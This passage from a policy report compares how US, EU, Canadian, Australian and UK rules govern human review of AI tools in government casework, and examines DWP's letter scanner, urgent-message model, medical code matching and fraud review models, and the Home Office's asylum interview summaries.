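A department can lower a tool's level, and with it the requirements for training and human involvement, by taking other precautions. The May 2026 version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the precaution points may deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a benefits tool scores 90 points for risk, or 53%, which puts it in level III. With 62 precaution points, the department can reduce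 the 90 to 76.5, or 45%, and the tool drops to level II. Under the 2023 text, its users then need no course, and the tool may decide cases without direct human involvement. The precautions that earn the discount concern consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. They may well make the tool safer, but they are a poor substitute for someone who can read a medical file. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must also choose the lowest-scoring option, which for a risk question makes the tool look safer.

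The second version of the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's AI policy, in force since December 2025, requires government staff to take training in responsible AI use. One of the ten principles in the UK's AI Playbook is having the right skills. Both cover AI use in general, and neither sets a standard for how well a caseworker must know the benefit rules.

### Authority, time and records

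The part of the second question about authority is easier to answer. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system. Canada's 2023 text requires a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV. The ICO's draft guidance, described in the first section, also includes a test for authority. M-25-21 is vaguer and requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases".

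No regime sets a minimum time for checking. Someone could argue that ten minutes for a 90-page file denies a reviewer the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires, or that such oversight isn't "suitable" under M-25-21. But Article 26 also leaves the organisation free to "organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the oversight measures the supplier specified. An agency would probably cite that clause if anyone challenged its staffing.

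Canada has considered requiring departments to document every human override and use the findings to correct problems. The Secretariat consulted on this and other amendments in November 2024, in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). At the two higher levels, staff would also have to review outputs "for accuracy and appropriateness". Override records would show where reviewers disagreed with a tool, but a low override rate could mean either that the tool is good or that staff are inattentive. A rate that fell to almost zero as caseloads rose would still be a reason to investigate.

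Later checking also depends on what the agency has kept. Article 26 requires organisations to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. US agencies may have more room to delete, because the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* allows them to treat some AI material as "intermediary" records, which they may destroy once they have created the next record in the chain. If an agency treated a model's summary this way and deleted it after sending the decision letter, an auditor could still reread the claimant's papers but could not see what the caseworker had been shown.

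### What happens when the tool stops

M-25-21 requires a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". It also imposes a stronger duty, that an agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices. A benefits agency can't do that safely unless someone or something else processes the claims, so the duty implies some manual capacity, but the memorandum lets the agency decide how much. It encourages agencies to retain "technical talent in AI roles". Its examples of people in AI-related roles range from data scientists to attorneys and do not include the officials who decide claims.

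The AI Act requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 15 mentions back-up plans only as one way for a supplier to make the system robust. These articles do not require the agency to work out how it would decide claims while the system is suspended.

Canada has the clearest continuity rule. At the higher impact levels, the 2023 text requires recovery strategies and business continuity plans "should the automated decision system be unavailable". A second server in another city could satisfy much of this requirement by keeping the tool running through a power cut. It would not help if a court had ruled the tool unlawful or the department had found a serious fault in the model, and in those cases the plan would need to rely on people instead.

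The continuity rule may since have been reworded or dropped. The draft amendments of November 2024 left it out, but the adopted text evidently differs from that draft, because the section numbers on the Secretariat's May 2026 page match neither the draft nor the 2023 version. The numbering leaves room for three requirements between those on gender-based analysis and legal advice, as in the 2023 version, while the draft had only two. That fits a decision to keep the continuity rule but doesn't prove it.

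In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's assessment questions cover whether staff are ready to step in or disengage a system. The UK playbook advises teams to have strategies for intervening and to know how to close a system down. Neither sets how much work staff must be able to handle without the system.

### The UK's transparency records

The UK also requires disclosure. Public bodies use a form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) to publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools. In 2024, the government made it mandatory for central departments when a tool significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. DWP's record for its letter scanner is one example.

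A full record covers the tool's owner, purpose, data, technical design and risks. The department explains under "Human review" how people check or use the output, and under "Required training" what staff must learn before they use the tool. Other fields cover appeals, how often staff use the tool, and the process it replaced.

These answers let an outsider compare a department's public assurances with its own description of the work. But the form does not require a department to say how many reviewers it has, how long they have for each case, how often they overrule the tool or how many planted errors they catch. The field on the previous process records how staff used to do the work, so a department could fill it in accurately even if everyone who worked that way had left years earlier.

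### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Must reviewers be competent and trained? | Must they have time and authority? | Must the agency plan for the tool's failure? | Must it keep enough staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US memorandum M-25-21**, deadline for high-impact uses 3 April 2026 | Yes, with periodic training specific to the system | "Suitable" oversight; no minimum time | Fail-safe "when practicable"; must stop a non-compliant use | No |
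| **EU AI Act**, Articles 14 and 26, applying to benefits systems from 2 December 2027 | Yes, both | Authority and "necessary support"; no minimum time | Must suspend a risky system; no duty to plan for manual work | No |
| **Canada's directive**, 2023 text, since amended | Documentation at level II, courses from level III | A person decides at levels III and IV; no minimum time | Yes, at the higher levels | No |
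| **Australia's AI policy**, second version, in force since December 2025 | General training for all staff | Named owner for each use in scope; no minimum time | Assessment covers readiness to intervene or disengage | No |
| **UK AI Playbook**, guidance since February 2025 | Recommended | "Meaningful human control" recommended; no minimum time | Intervention strategies recommended | No |
| **UK Data (Use and Access) Act**, section 80, in force since 5 February 2026 | Not in the Act; the ICO's draft guidance tests competence | Involvement must be "meaningful"; no minimum time | No | No |

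Every regime except the UK Act covers training, and the UK regulator's draft guidance partly fills that gap. None of the regimes covers staffing levels or requires agencies to keep caseworkers practised at working unaided. The closest provisions are the duties to stop a faulty tool and Canada's continuity plans, but an agency could comply with either on paper without employing more caseworkers.

There are good reasons for the difference. The right number of reviewers depends on the tool's error rate and the length of the files, so a fixed ratio would be wrong for most agencies. Staffing is also a budget decision, and ministers and legislatures are reluctant to give up control of budgets. Older deadlines for paying claims do push agencies to have enough capacity, but an agency can meet a deadline just as well with a faster tool as with more people. A rule could still require agencies to report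 how many cases a week they could decide by hand.

### Compliance in the United States

M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compared agencies' public inventories after the deadline, and its reporters contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had withdrawn four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA had not completed the independent review of its one high-impact use. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventory and did not respond.

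Staff may have had training that the paperwork doesn't record, and a completed field doesn't prove that the training worked. The withdrawals at Veterans Affairs are better evidence that the deadline affected what agencies did, although FedScoop did not report the reason for each withdrawal.

Some agencies instead reclassified their tools as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records system, and the Department of Energy did it for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot. That may have been correct, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But agencies can interpret the same test loosely. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among its presumed high-impact uses, yet in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants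 probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). A benefits agency could make the same argument for a tool that supports the evaluation of claimants.

Formal waivers were rare. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice if meeting it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. In April FedScoop found one in use, which waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because waivers were so rare, whether the rules apply to a tool probably depends more on how the agency classifies it.

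Waivers may become more common at the Department of Homeland Security, which decides immigration applications as well as policing the border. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reported that the department's new directive, in effect since September 2026, lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in it. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. But the directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so M-25-21's reporting and annual renewal requirements should still apply to high-impact tools. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects a capable officer to find a justification anyway.

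An agency can also have too few people to oversee its AI. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts, saying "we just don't have the resources anymore". He was talking about IT and security tools, for which he wanted AI agents with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring, so his remarks are not evidence of how his department handles benefits. But a benefits office with the same shortage could fully meet M-25-21's training requirement by training the few reviewers it had left.

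## Letter sorting and claim processing at the UK Department for Work and Pensions

DWP has published transparency records for several of its casework tools. Outsiders can learn more about how the tools' work is checked from the entries on review and training than from ministers' assurances. The tools sort letters, flag urgent messages, match illnesses to codes and score requests for early payment. None of them writes text, so their mistakes are wrong or missing labels, which are much easier to count than faults in a summary, but DWP has published error rates for only some of the tools.

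### From the envelope to the daily list

The letter scanner reads "white mail", DWP's name for post that has no automatic handling rules, roughly everything except DWP's own forms. In a slide presentation, Anderton, a delivery lead at the DWP Garage, put the volume of white mail at 8 million items a year. The Garage is DWP's partnership with the consultancy Accenture, whose developers did most of the work on the scanner.

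Anne Marsh's PIP questionnaire is a DWP form, so the scanner would not read it. But she might later send a handwritten letter giving her new address and mentioning that she moved in with her sister because she had fallen behind with the rent and was going without meals.

DWP's mail unit scans the letter. The system checks that the image is usable and converts the handwriting into text. DWP calls this conversion highly precise but gives no error rate. Software then redacts personal data, which DWP says also keeps protected characteristics away from the model. That can't be literally true, because disability is a protected characteristic in British equality law and mental health is one of the things the scanner looks for. Presumably the software removes names, addresses and reference numbers and leaves the account of someone's circumstances.

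The Vulnerability Scanner checks the redacted text for eight themes, including suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, drug and alcohol misuse, and financial hardship. If a theme matches, the letter's ID and the theme go on a daily list. An analytics team assesses the list and passes cases to the office that handles the benefit or to a team that supports vulnerable claimants. Staff there can open the scanned letter and decide whether to step in.

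If no theme fits, the text goes to a second tool, Whitemail Insights, which gives it one of nine subject labels, such as "change of address" or "change of bank", so that staff can send it to the right office. If the scanner picks up the missed meals in Marsh's letter, someone should look at it soon. Otherwise the letter joins the ordinary queue as a change of address, which is correct but omits the missed meals, the more important half of the letter.

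### How BART sorts a letter

Both tools use BART, a model that Facebook's AI researchers released in 2019. It has about 406 million parameters, the numbers set during training. The version DWP chose is trained to identify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "she sold her car last week" implies "she used to own a car", contradicts "she has never owned a car" and leaves open whether the car was red.

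To sort letters this way, the scanner turns each theme into a statement, such as "this person is in financial hardship", and the model estimates the probability that the letter implies it. The scanner flags the letter if the probability is above a threshold. If Marsh's letter gets 0.75 for financial hardship, she goes on the list with a threshold of 0.7 but not 0.8.

This method is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no letters that staff have already labelled. That suits a department that wants to keep claimants' letters out of training data. But the results depend on how the team words each statement, and DWP's developers had to calibrate both the thresholds and the synonyms for the labels.

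BART can write text, but here it only produces scores, so it cannot invent details such as a hip operation, as a model that writes summaries can. Anderton calls the scanner "Gen AI" in the slides, which is misleading as this report uses the term. As with any triage tool, missed letters are harder to find than false alarms. A current model would probably recognise more indirect descriptions of a crisis, but DWP would still have to measure how many it missed.

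### How DWP tested the scanner

During development, DWP used at least 15 synthetic documents for each theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted letters from its real post. The team used this material to set the thresholds and to measure performance. It made sure the model "performed without failure" on the test set, which presumably means every label was correct.

Fifteen correct answers out of 15 is weak evidence. A scanner that caught only 82% of letters about domestic abuse would still get all 15 right about one time in twenty. That calculation assumes that nobody had tuned the scanner on the test letters and that they resemble real ones, but synthetic letters probably describe a problem more plainly than a frightened person would.

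After launch, staff reviewed the scanner's output by hand every day, and the team refined the thresholds further. This was a much better test because it used real post. DWP doesn't report how many letters the reviewers read or whether any of them were unflagged, but it does report that precision improved as the thresholds changed. If the team improved precision by raising the thresholds, recall cannot have gone up and may well have fallen, since a higher threshold only removes letters from the list. DWP calculated precision and recall during development but hasn't published either figure.

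DWP entered "N/A" under "required training". It may have meant that staff don't operate the scanner themselves, and it says elsewhere that the daily list goes to "trained staff". But people who work from the list also need to know what kinds of letter tend to be missing from it. DWP also reported that its reviews of security, data protection and performance, which included internal audit and an external assessment, found no key risk at any stage. However, one obvious risk is that the scanner treats a letter about suicide as routine, and DWP lists missed messages as a risk in the record for its older message tool.

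### Who would notice a letter that the scanner missed

DWP responds that the scanner adds to its existing casework processes, which are still in place. A clerk who updates Marsh's address will have her letter and can refer her for help. The person most likely to notice that she is going hungry is therefore a clerk assigned to change her address, who may not see the letter until it has waited in a queue.

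In principle, this leaves Marsh no worse off than before DWP had a scanner. But she could be worse off if clerks began to assume that the urgent letters had already gone elsewhere, or if the label "change of address" led them to stop reading once they had found the address. Either would be automation bias, and DWP has published no evidence on whether it happens. Workload matters too, and Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming 'vulnerable' claimants* (2026) suggests that staff have little time to read carefully.

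DWP also says that it improves the scanner in response to user feedback. That feedback could include letters that clerks found for themselves, but DWP's record doesn't mention any regular sampling of unflagged letters. The ordinary reading of letters would matter even more if the scanner went down, for instance in a cyber-attack. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes such an attack on the benefits system in November 2026.

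Claimants would struggle to notice the problem themselves. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) reports that DWP's data protection assessment said people whose letters the tool scans "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Meagan Levin of Turn2us, a charity for people in financial difficulty, called the processing of medical and financial details without claimants' knowledge and consent "deeply troubling". DWP's documents partly address the concern by saying that it encrypts the data, and DWP published its record of the tool ten months later. But if Marsh hears nothing about her missed meals, she has no reason to suspect that software sorted her letter as routine.

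### Urgent messages in Universal Credit

DWP has been more open about an older kind of tool. Claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can write to their case managers through an online journal. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a program that highlights in red the messages that may indicate a risk of harm. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) connects the program with plans for "identifying serious harm risks" that DWP's most senior official had described to MPs.

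The program uses logistic regression, not a language model. It searches each message for set words and phrases, gives each one a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a message starts at −5, "evicted" adds 3 and "tonight" adds 1.5. The total is −0.5, which converts to a probability of 38%. If the claimant types "evikted" and the program doesn't recognise it, the total drops to −3.5 and the probability to 3%. DWP acknowledges that unusual spelling can lead to wrong predictions.

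In 2024 the tool's precision was 15.3% and its recall was 79.7%. It now reads about 2 million messages a month. DWP has not published the share of messages that are urgent, so the figures below are based on an assumed share of 1%.

| Messages in a month | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 16,000 | 88,000 | 104,000 |
| **Not flagged** | 4,000 | 1,892,000 | 1,896,000 |
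| **Total** | 20,000 | 1,980,000 | 2,000,000 |

In the first row, the tool flags about 16,000 urgent messages, which is 79.7% (the recall) of 20,000. Dividing 16,000 by the precision, 15.3%, gives the total number of flags. If only 0.2% of messages were urgent and recall and precision stayed the same, the tool would produce about 21,000 flags and miss about 800 urgent messages.

The assumed 1% is close to the share of urgent messages in the data DWP used to build the tool, 53,635 urgent messages and about 5.35 million others. This doesn't confirm the assumption, because the others were a random sample whose size DWP chose.

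The tool is useful despite its low precision. In the example, a flagged message is about 70 times as likely to be urgent as an unflagged one, so it makes sense to read the flagged messages first. DWP says it expects low precision when looking for something so rare. But case managers have to open six or seven flagged messages for each urgent one, and some might start to take the flags less seriously.

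Case managers still review all unflagged messages in the ordinary way and can add a flag the tool missed, so the 4,000 people in the example would usually get a later reply rather than none. The delay could still be serious for someone facing eviction that night. But the manual flagging that the tool replaced took over 24 hours, so most urgent messages probably get attention sooner than they did before.

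Recall may be lower than 79.7%. The specialists who labelled the original data only looked at messages with particular key words, and DWP accepts that some urgent messages without those words may be labelled non-urgent. DWP doesn't explain how it identified missed messages in 2024. If it used similar labels and, for example, the system missed another 5,000 urgent messages a month that had none of the key words, true recall would be about 64%.

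DWP's plans for monitoring the tool have a related weakness, which is that they don't list low recall as a reason to retrain it. DWP tracks the tool's accuracy and precision on a dashboard and can retrain it if either becomes unacceptable. Accuracy, the share of all messages that the tool labels correctly, is a poor guide when urgent messages are rare. In the example, a tool that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, compared with 95% for the real tool.

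Checking recall properly would take little staff time. In the example, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would contain about 21 urgent ones, and one person spending 30 seconds on each message could read the sample in a little over two weeks. The reader would need the skill of the specialists who used to flag messages by hand, so DWP has good reason to keep some of them practised at it.

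### Matching medical conditions to codes

Employment and Support Allowance (ESA) is a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. Applicants type their condition into a free-text box, and DWP has to match it to an entry in its list. From July 2020 a program did this by comparing spellings, but it was right only 35% of the time. Anderton's slides show that it matched "complex PTSD" to "coma" and a torn rotator cuff, a shoulder injury, to "termination of pregnancy".

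DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* describes the replacement, a small language model that compares meanings. The model turns the applicant's words into a list of 384 numbers and picks the condition whose numbers are closest. It picked the right condition in 87% of 360 real cases.

Williamson (2025), in *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims*, questioned the figure because the sample was small. But with 360 cases, chance would usually move the result by less than four percentage points. A bigger weakness is that DWP collected the conditions during a few hours of live use, so the sample may not be typical. The department planned to check a fresh sample once the model was live, but it says this check is "still outstanding" because the staff who run the service seem content with the accuracy.

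Elsewhere in the same record, DWP gives a monthly average of 91.4% and says it constantly reviews the figure. Both statements could be true if the average is based on how often agents correct a match, but then every mistake an agent overlooked would count as a success.

DWP has designed the human check better for claims than for letters. Agents get an on-screen task to compare the code with the application and the medical evidence, and staff have been trained not to simply accept the result. DWP also lists human review that is not "meaningful" as a risk. The comparison is short, involving a few words from the claimant and a code.

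Better matching may make the remaining errors harder to spot. An agent who sees "coma" beside "complex PTSD" will correct it at once. DWP cites the new model's match of "chronic fatigue" to "fatigue" as a success, but its list also has an entry for chronic fatigue syndrome, which some applicants who write "chronic fatigue" probably mean. An agent would have to read the medical evidence to find out. Anderton reported 15,000 cases in ten days. At 87% accuracy, that leaves agents about 195 wrong matches a day to catch, and nobody has published how many they do catch.

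The time savings are also uncertain. According to Anderton's slides, the old program saved 40,000 hours on 735,000 cases, or about 3.3 minutes per case. DWP's later totals, which include the language model, are 42,500 hours and over 780,000 cases, again about 3.3 minutes per case. If the model had spared agents most of their corrections, the saving per case should have risen. DWP may have calculated the hours by multiplying the number of cases by a fixed time saving, in which case the total would not reflect how long agents spend checking.

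Campaigners also worry about bias. Big Issue's *Warning after DWP reveals how it uses AI to make decisions* reported a warning that training data may contain "troubling and damaging stereotypes" of disabled people, and the data for this model did include years of Reddit comments. DWP replies that the model receives only the condition, never the claimant's name, address or gender, and that an agent makes every decision. In one passage of its record, however, DWP describes the eligibility decision as made "by the system - with the agent overseeing". This looks like careless drafting, since DWP says several times elsewhere that the agent decides.

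### Aigent and A-cubed

Apart from a trial of Microsoft's Copilot, DWP's best-known attempt to have a model write for caseworkers was Aigent. It summarised evidence for PIP decision letters, and a summary could leave out a sentence like Marsh's about resting until the afternoon. Another prototype, A-cubed, was meant to give work coaches, the staff who help people into jobs, quick access to advice. DWP presented both as promising examples in November 2024. Toth reported that it had dropped them, along with several other prototypes, by January 2025.

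A government spokesperson said that such projects are "deliberately short" and that later work can use the lessons from them. This is a reasonable way to experiment, and a pilot is easy to drop while the old way of working is intact, which it may not be after years of use. But the spokesperson didn't explain why these two ended. An account of what Aigent left out of its summaries would be useful to every agency considering a similar tool.

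Rick Burgess of the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People told Williamson that when a pilot fails badly, DWP "just quietly disappears" it, and that the people who worked on it have often signed confidentiality agreements. The National Audit Office's October 2026 report, *DWP's approach to innovation*, was more favourable. It found that DWP was experimenting in valuable ways and adjusting its approach to the level of risk, but had more to do to share what it learns, even internally.

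Bundle Builder, a less ambitious tool also from the Garage, remains in use. It reads and arranges existing documents for benefit appeals, and 26 benefit areas use it, according to Anderton's slides. This is closer to indexing than summarising, so a tribunal still works from the original papers.

### Selecting Universal Credit claims for review

DWP also uses models to decide whose claims staff should examine. Since 2021, one model has scored requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans for people waiting for their first payment. The record for DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes it as a classifier that assesses the risk of each request before DWP pays the advance.

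Williamson reported that the model and the checks that follow it were more likely to wrongly flag people from some groups, citing documents that DWP released under freedom of information law. The differences by age, nationality and other characteristics were statistically significant. Neil Couling, a senior official, had told MPs that "you have to [have] bias to catch fraudsters" and that what matters is whether the bias is lawful.

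According to Public Law Project, DWP first kept its fairness analysis private, arguing that publication could "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates". Public Law Project has since published a DWP assessment in which the department considers the statistics alongside the scale of the fraud and the delays for people whose requests the model refers, to judge whether the model is a "reasonable and proportionate" control.

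Outside groups disagree about how much this openness has achieved. Big Brother Watch complains in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that DWP now withholds details it once disclosed. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, told Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, that departments must be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning if they want public confidence. By contrast, Foxglove found no sign in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that one fraud algorithm led to unfair targeting of disabled people, though it thought DWP should have published the facts before using the algorithm.

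The newest tool is a model that identifies Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether someone is getting the right amount. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review may find fraud, an overpayment or an underpayment. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that DWP was testing the model in live use. Researchers warned that it could disadvantage some claimants. The department replied that AI would only help to choose cases and that staff would make all decisions.

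A month earlier, Greenwood (2026) had told Parliament in *Social Security Benefits* that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The two statements are compatible because a review is not a fraud investigation, though it can uncover fraud. Greenwood also said DWP is investing in up to 3,000 additional counter-fraud staff, so the department is adding people who can examine cases by hand in this area.

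The promise that staff will decide covers the result of a review but not the experience of going through one. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant describes how repeated reviews affected her, even though DWP knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. There is no indication that AI selected her, but her account shows that being selected can harm a claimant even if the payment never changes. DWP could reduce that risk by checking for known vulnerabilities before it sends out a review, and the flags from letters and journal messages might help.

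As with the missed letters, staff who review only the claims the model selects will learn nothing about the underpaid or overpaid people whose claims it did not select. The MP who questioned Greenwood asked what proportion of AI referrals investigators upheld and how the results differed by protected characteristic. DWP could publish those figures for the live test, alongside the results for claims it chose at random.

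## Summaries of asylum interviews at the UK Home Office

DWP dropped Aigent, its prototype for summarising evidence, but the Home Office now uses a similar tool daily in asylum cases. The Home Office has published no transparency record for this tool or for the one that searches its country policy. Most public information comes from a short evaluation of pilots in 2024, ministers' answers to Parliament and freedom of information requests.

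### What the two tools do

People who claim asylum explain in an interview why they fear going home. The Home Office usually records the interview and types it up, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The decision-maker, the official who decides the claim, may not have conducted the interview. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), the legal opinion on the two tools, the decision-maker has to settle whether the applicant really fears persecution for a reason such as religion or political opinion. If so, the decision-maker must also settle whether persecution is reasonably likely if the applicant returns.

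The summary tool condenses this transcript. The policy search tool has a chat window where decision-makers type questions, such as how the police in a certain country treat gay men.

Suppose an applicant mentions on page 31 of her transcript that the police came back to her mother's house a month after she fled, which suggests they are still looking for her. A summary could leave this out as easily as a summary of Anne Marsh's questionnaire could leave out her hours of rest.

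### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of two AI tools in four decision-making units, two units for each tool. Staff logged their own cases, and a comparison group in each pilot worked without the tool.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| **Dates in 2024** | May to June, then September to October | October to December |
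| **Staff with the tool** | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| **Staff without it** | 15 in each round | 30 |
| **Cases logged with the tool** | 334 | 270 |
| **Cases logged without it** | 95 | 214 |
| **Average saving per case** | 23 minutes (32%) on reviewing the transcript | 37 minutes on research |
| **Survey responses** | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |

The 37 minutes consisted of about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The Home Office left the six responses from the second round of summaries out of its analysis, so the published opinions of that tool come from 26 people. About 20 of them said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 17 wanted to keep using it, but only 11 thought it gave the right amount of information. Six of the 26 were not fully confident in its contents, which is the "23%" that ministers and critics have both quoted since.

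Byline Times' *Why the Home Office's 'AI Asylum Success Story' Was Anything But*, by a writer at the campaign group Foxglove, repeats a press report that half of the caseworkers who tested the summary tool said it gave them incorrect information. The evaluation contains no such figure. The claim may come from a misreading of the finding that only 42% got the right amount of information, which concerns length or coverage rather than accuracy. The article also reports that the Home Office had told the media the tool would save 44 years of working time, but according to the evaluation, judging value for money would need a larger sample.

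Reviewers also checked a sample of decisions from each pilot using Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system. Similar proportions passed with and without the tools, and no reviewer blamed the summary tool for a failure. This is weak evidence that the summaries do no harm. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size, but even if reviewers had checked all 429 cases in the summary pilot, a gap of about 11 percentage points between the groups could have been due to chance. The margin is that wide mainly because so many decisions fail anyway. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that only 51% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to March 2025.

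The pilot was also a poor test of over-reliance. Staff logged about three cases each in every eight-week round, which gave them little time to start relying on the summaries. The Home Office interviewed 11 users about the risk, and none felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. But a decision-maker who missed the police visit because the summary left it out would have given the same answer.

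### The faulty summaries that caseworkers never saw

Technical specialists reviewed each summary for accuracy before any caseworker used it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete and removed them from the pilot. Caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

Having a specialist approve the summaries first was the right way to protect the applicants, but it means the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would have found the faults. The finding on decision quality also applies only to approved summaries. A service that sends the model's text straight to the decision-maker would be different and less safe.

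The Home Office could have closed this gap easily. It had a set of real summaries with known faults and the transcripts behind them. It could have given both to caseworkers in a mock exercise, under normal time limits and with no effect on any applicant's claim, and counted how many faults they caught.

The technical specialists probably missed some faults. They also check asylum decisions, and senior caseworkers review those checks. Tuckett reports that the checks were satisfactory in only 38% of reviews in the year to October 2025. Checking a summary is a different task, so the figure doesn't apply directly, but it is a reason to treat 9% as a minimum.

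Caseworkers who doubted a summary had no quick way to check it, because the summaries gave no references to the transcript. The designers left references out to keep the pilot simple, and some users said this reduced the time they saved. The search tool did provide references, and users reported getting sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. References would help caseworkers catch invented or distorted facts by letting them compare the summary with the cited page. They would help much less with omissions, because a summary that leaves out a police visit would have no reference to the page that describes it.

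### Where the 23 minutes came from

If the 23 minutes saved was 32% of the usual time, decision-makers spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without the tool (23 divided by 0.32) and about 49 with it. The evaluation doesn't say whether the 49 minutes included reading the summary.

Decision-makers are supposed to read all the evidence, with or without a summary, and they may have done so in 49 minutes. Someone returning to a case after several weeks, or reading an interview that a colleague conducted, has to work out who everyone is and what the claim is based on. Users described the summary as a refresher that helped with this.

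With the summary, decision-makers may also have reread less of the transcript. Suppose a decision-maker reads the transcript once in 45 minutes and spends another 27 rereading parts of it while writing the decision. If she looked up most of those points in the summary instead, she could save 23 minutes and still have read every page, although some of the facts in her decision would come from the model's text.

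The remaining possibility is that staff read less. If they read at their usual pace and saved time only by skipping pages, they left about a third of each transcript unread, or 16 pages out of 50. Illingworth (2026) argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. That is true of skipped pages and partly true of rereading, but a summary that helps a decision-maker understand the case faster can save time without replacing any of the record.

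Part of the saving could also be measurement error. Staff reported their own times, and the comparison group had only 15 people in each round, so a few slow readers could have noticeably raised its average.

The Home Office could tell these explanations apart using page-view logs from its case system and results on transcripts where the summary omits a known fact.

| Explanation | What the logs would show | What would happen to a fact missing from the summary |
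|---|---|---|
| **Quicker orientation** | Views of every page, but shorter ones | Most staff would still find it |
| **Less rereading** | One full reading, then fewer returns | Staff would see it once but might forget it when writing |
| **Less reading** | Some pages with no views, or views of a few seconds | Most staff would miss it |

The logs alone would not be enough, since a person can scroll through a page without taking it in. A safeguard in the policy search tool has the same weakness. According to the evaluation, decision-makers "need to access" the full country note before they decide, but they could open it without reading it.

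The main check on whether staff have read everything in an interview is the ordinary quality assurance of decisions. Norris told Parliament that this includes checking whether the decision-maker considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. The routine sample covers 2% of decisions, according to Tuckett. A checker can see from a decision letter whether it deals with the interview, but not whether its writer read the whole transcript.

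Staff also have reasons to hurry. In Tuckett's survey of decision-makers in July 2025, 84% of 252 respondents said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 2% said quality. Managers told the inspectors that they valued quantity and quality equally. Staff are probably more tempted to skip pages under live targets than they were in a pilot they knew the Home Office was studying.

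### Launch and the first error figures

The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring accuracy closely afterwards. On 20 April 2026, Norris answered an MP's question about error rates with the figures from the 2024 pilot. The summary tool went live on 27 April. Norris's answer the next day indicated that the department was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool and collect feedback. He said it would use expert testing and a feedback inbox, as with the policy search tool.

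New decision-makers get a nine-week programme on asylum law and policy, the minister Lord Hanson said in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Sheffield asks about training for asylum application caseworkers* (2026). This gives them some of the knowledge they need to recognise an important fact. He also described a mentoring framework, but 44% of the decision-makers in Tuckett's survey said they had received no mentoring. Open Rights Group complains in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that the Home Office refused to give details of training in the tools themselves and gave conflicting accounts of it.

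Specialists no longer screen every summary. They checked 203 between April and July. According to Home Office disclosures reported by Illingworth, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Summaries that fail or that a specialist flags go to a second review, so the other 19 were presumably flagged. Specialists had carried out 56 second reviews, in which 30 summaries (15% of the original 203) failed again.

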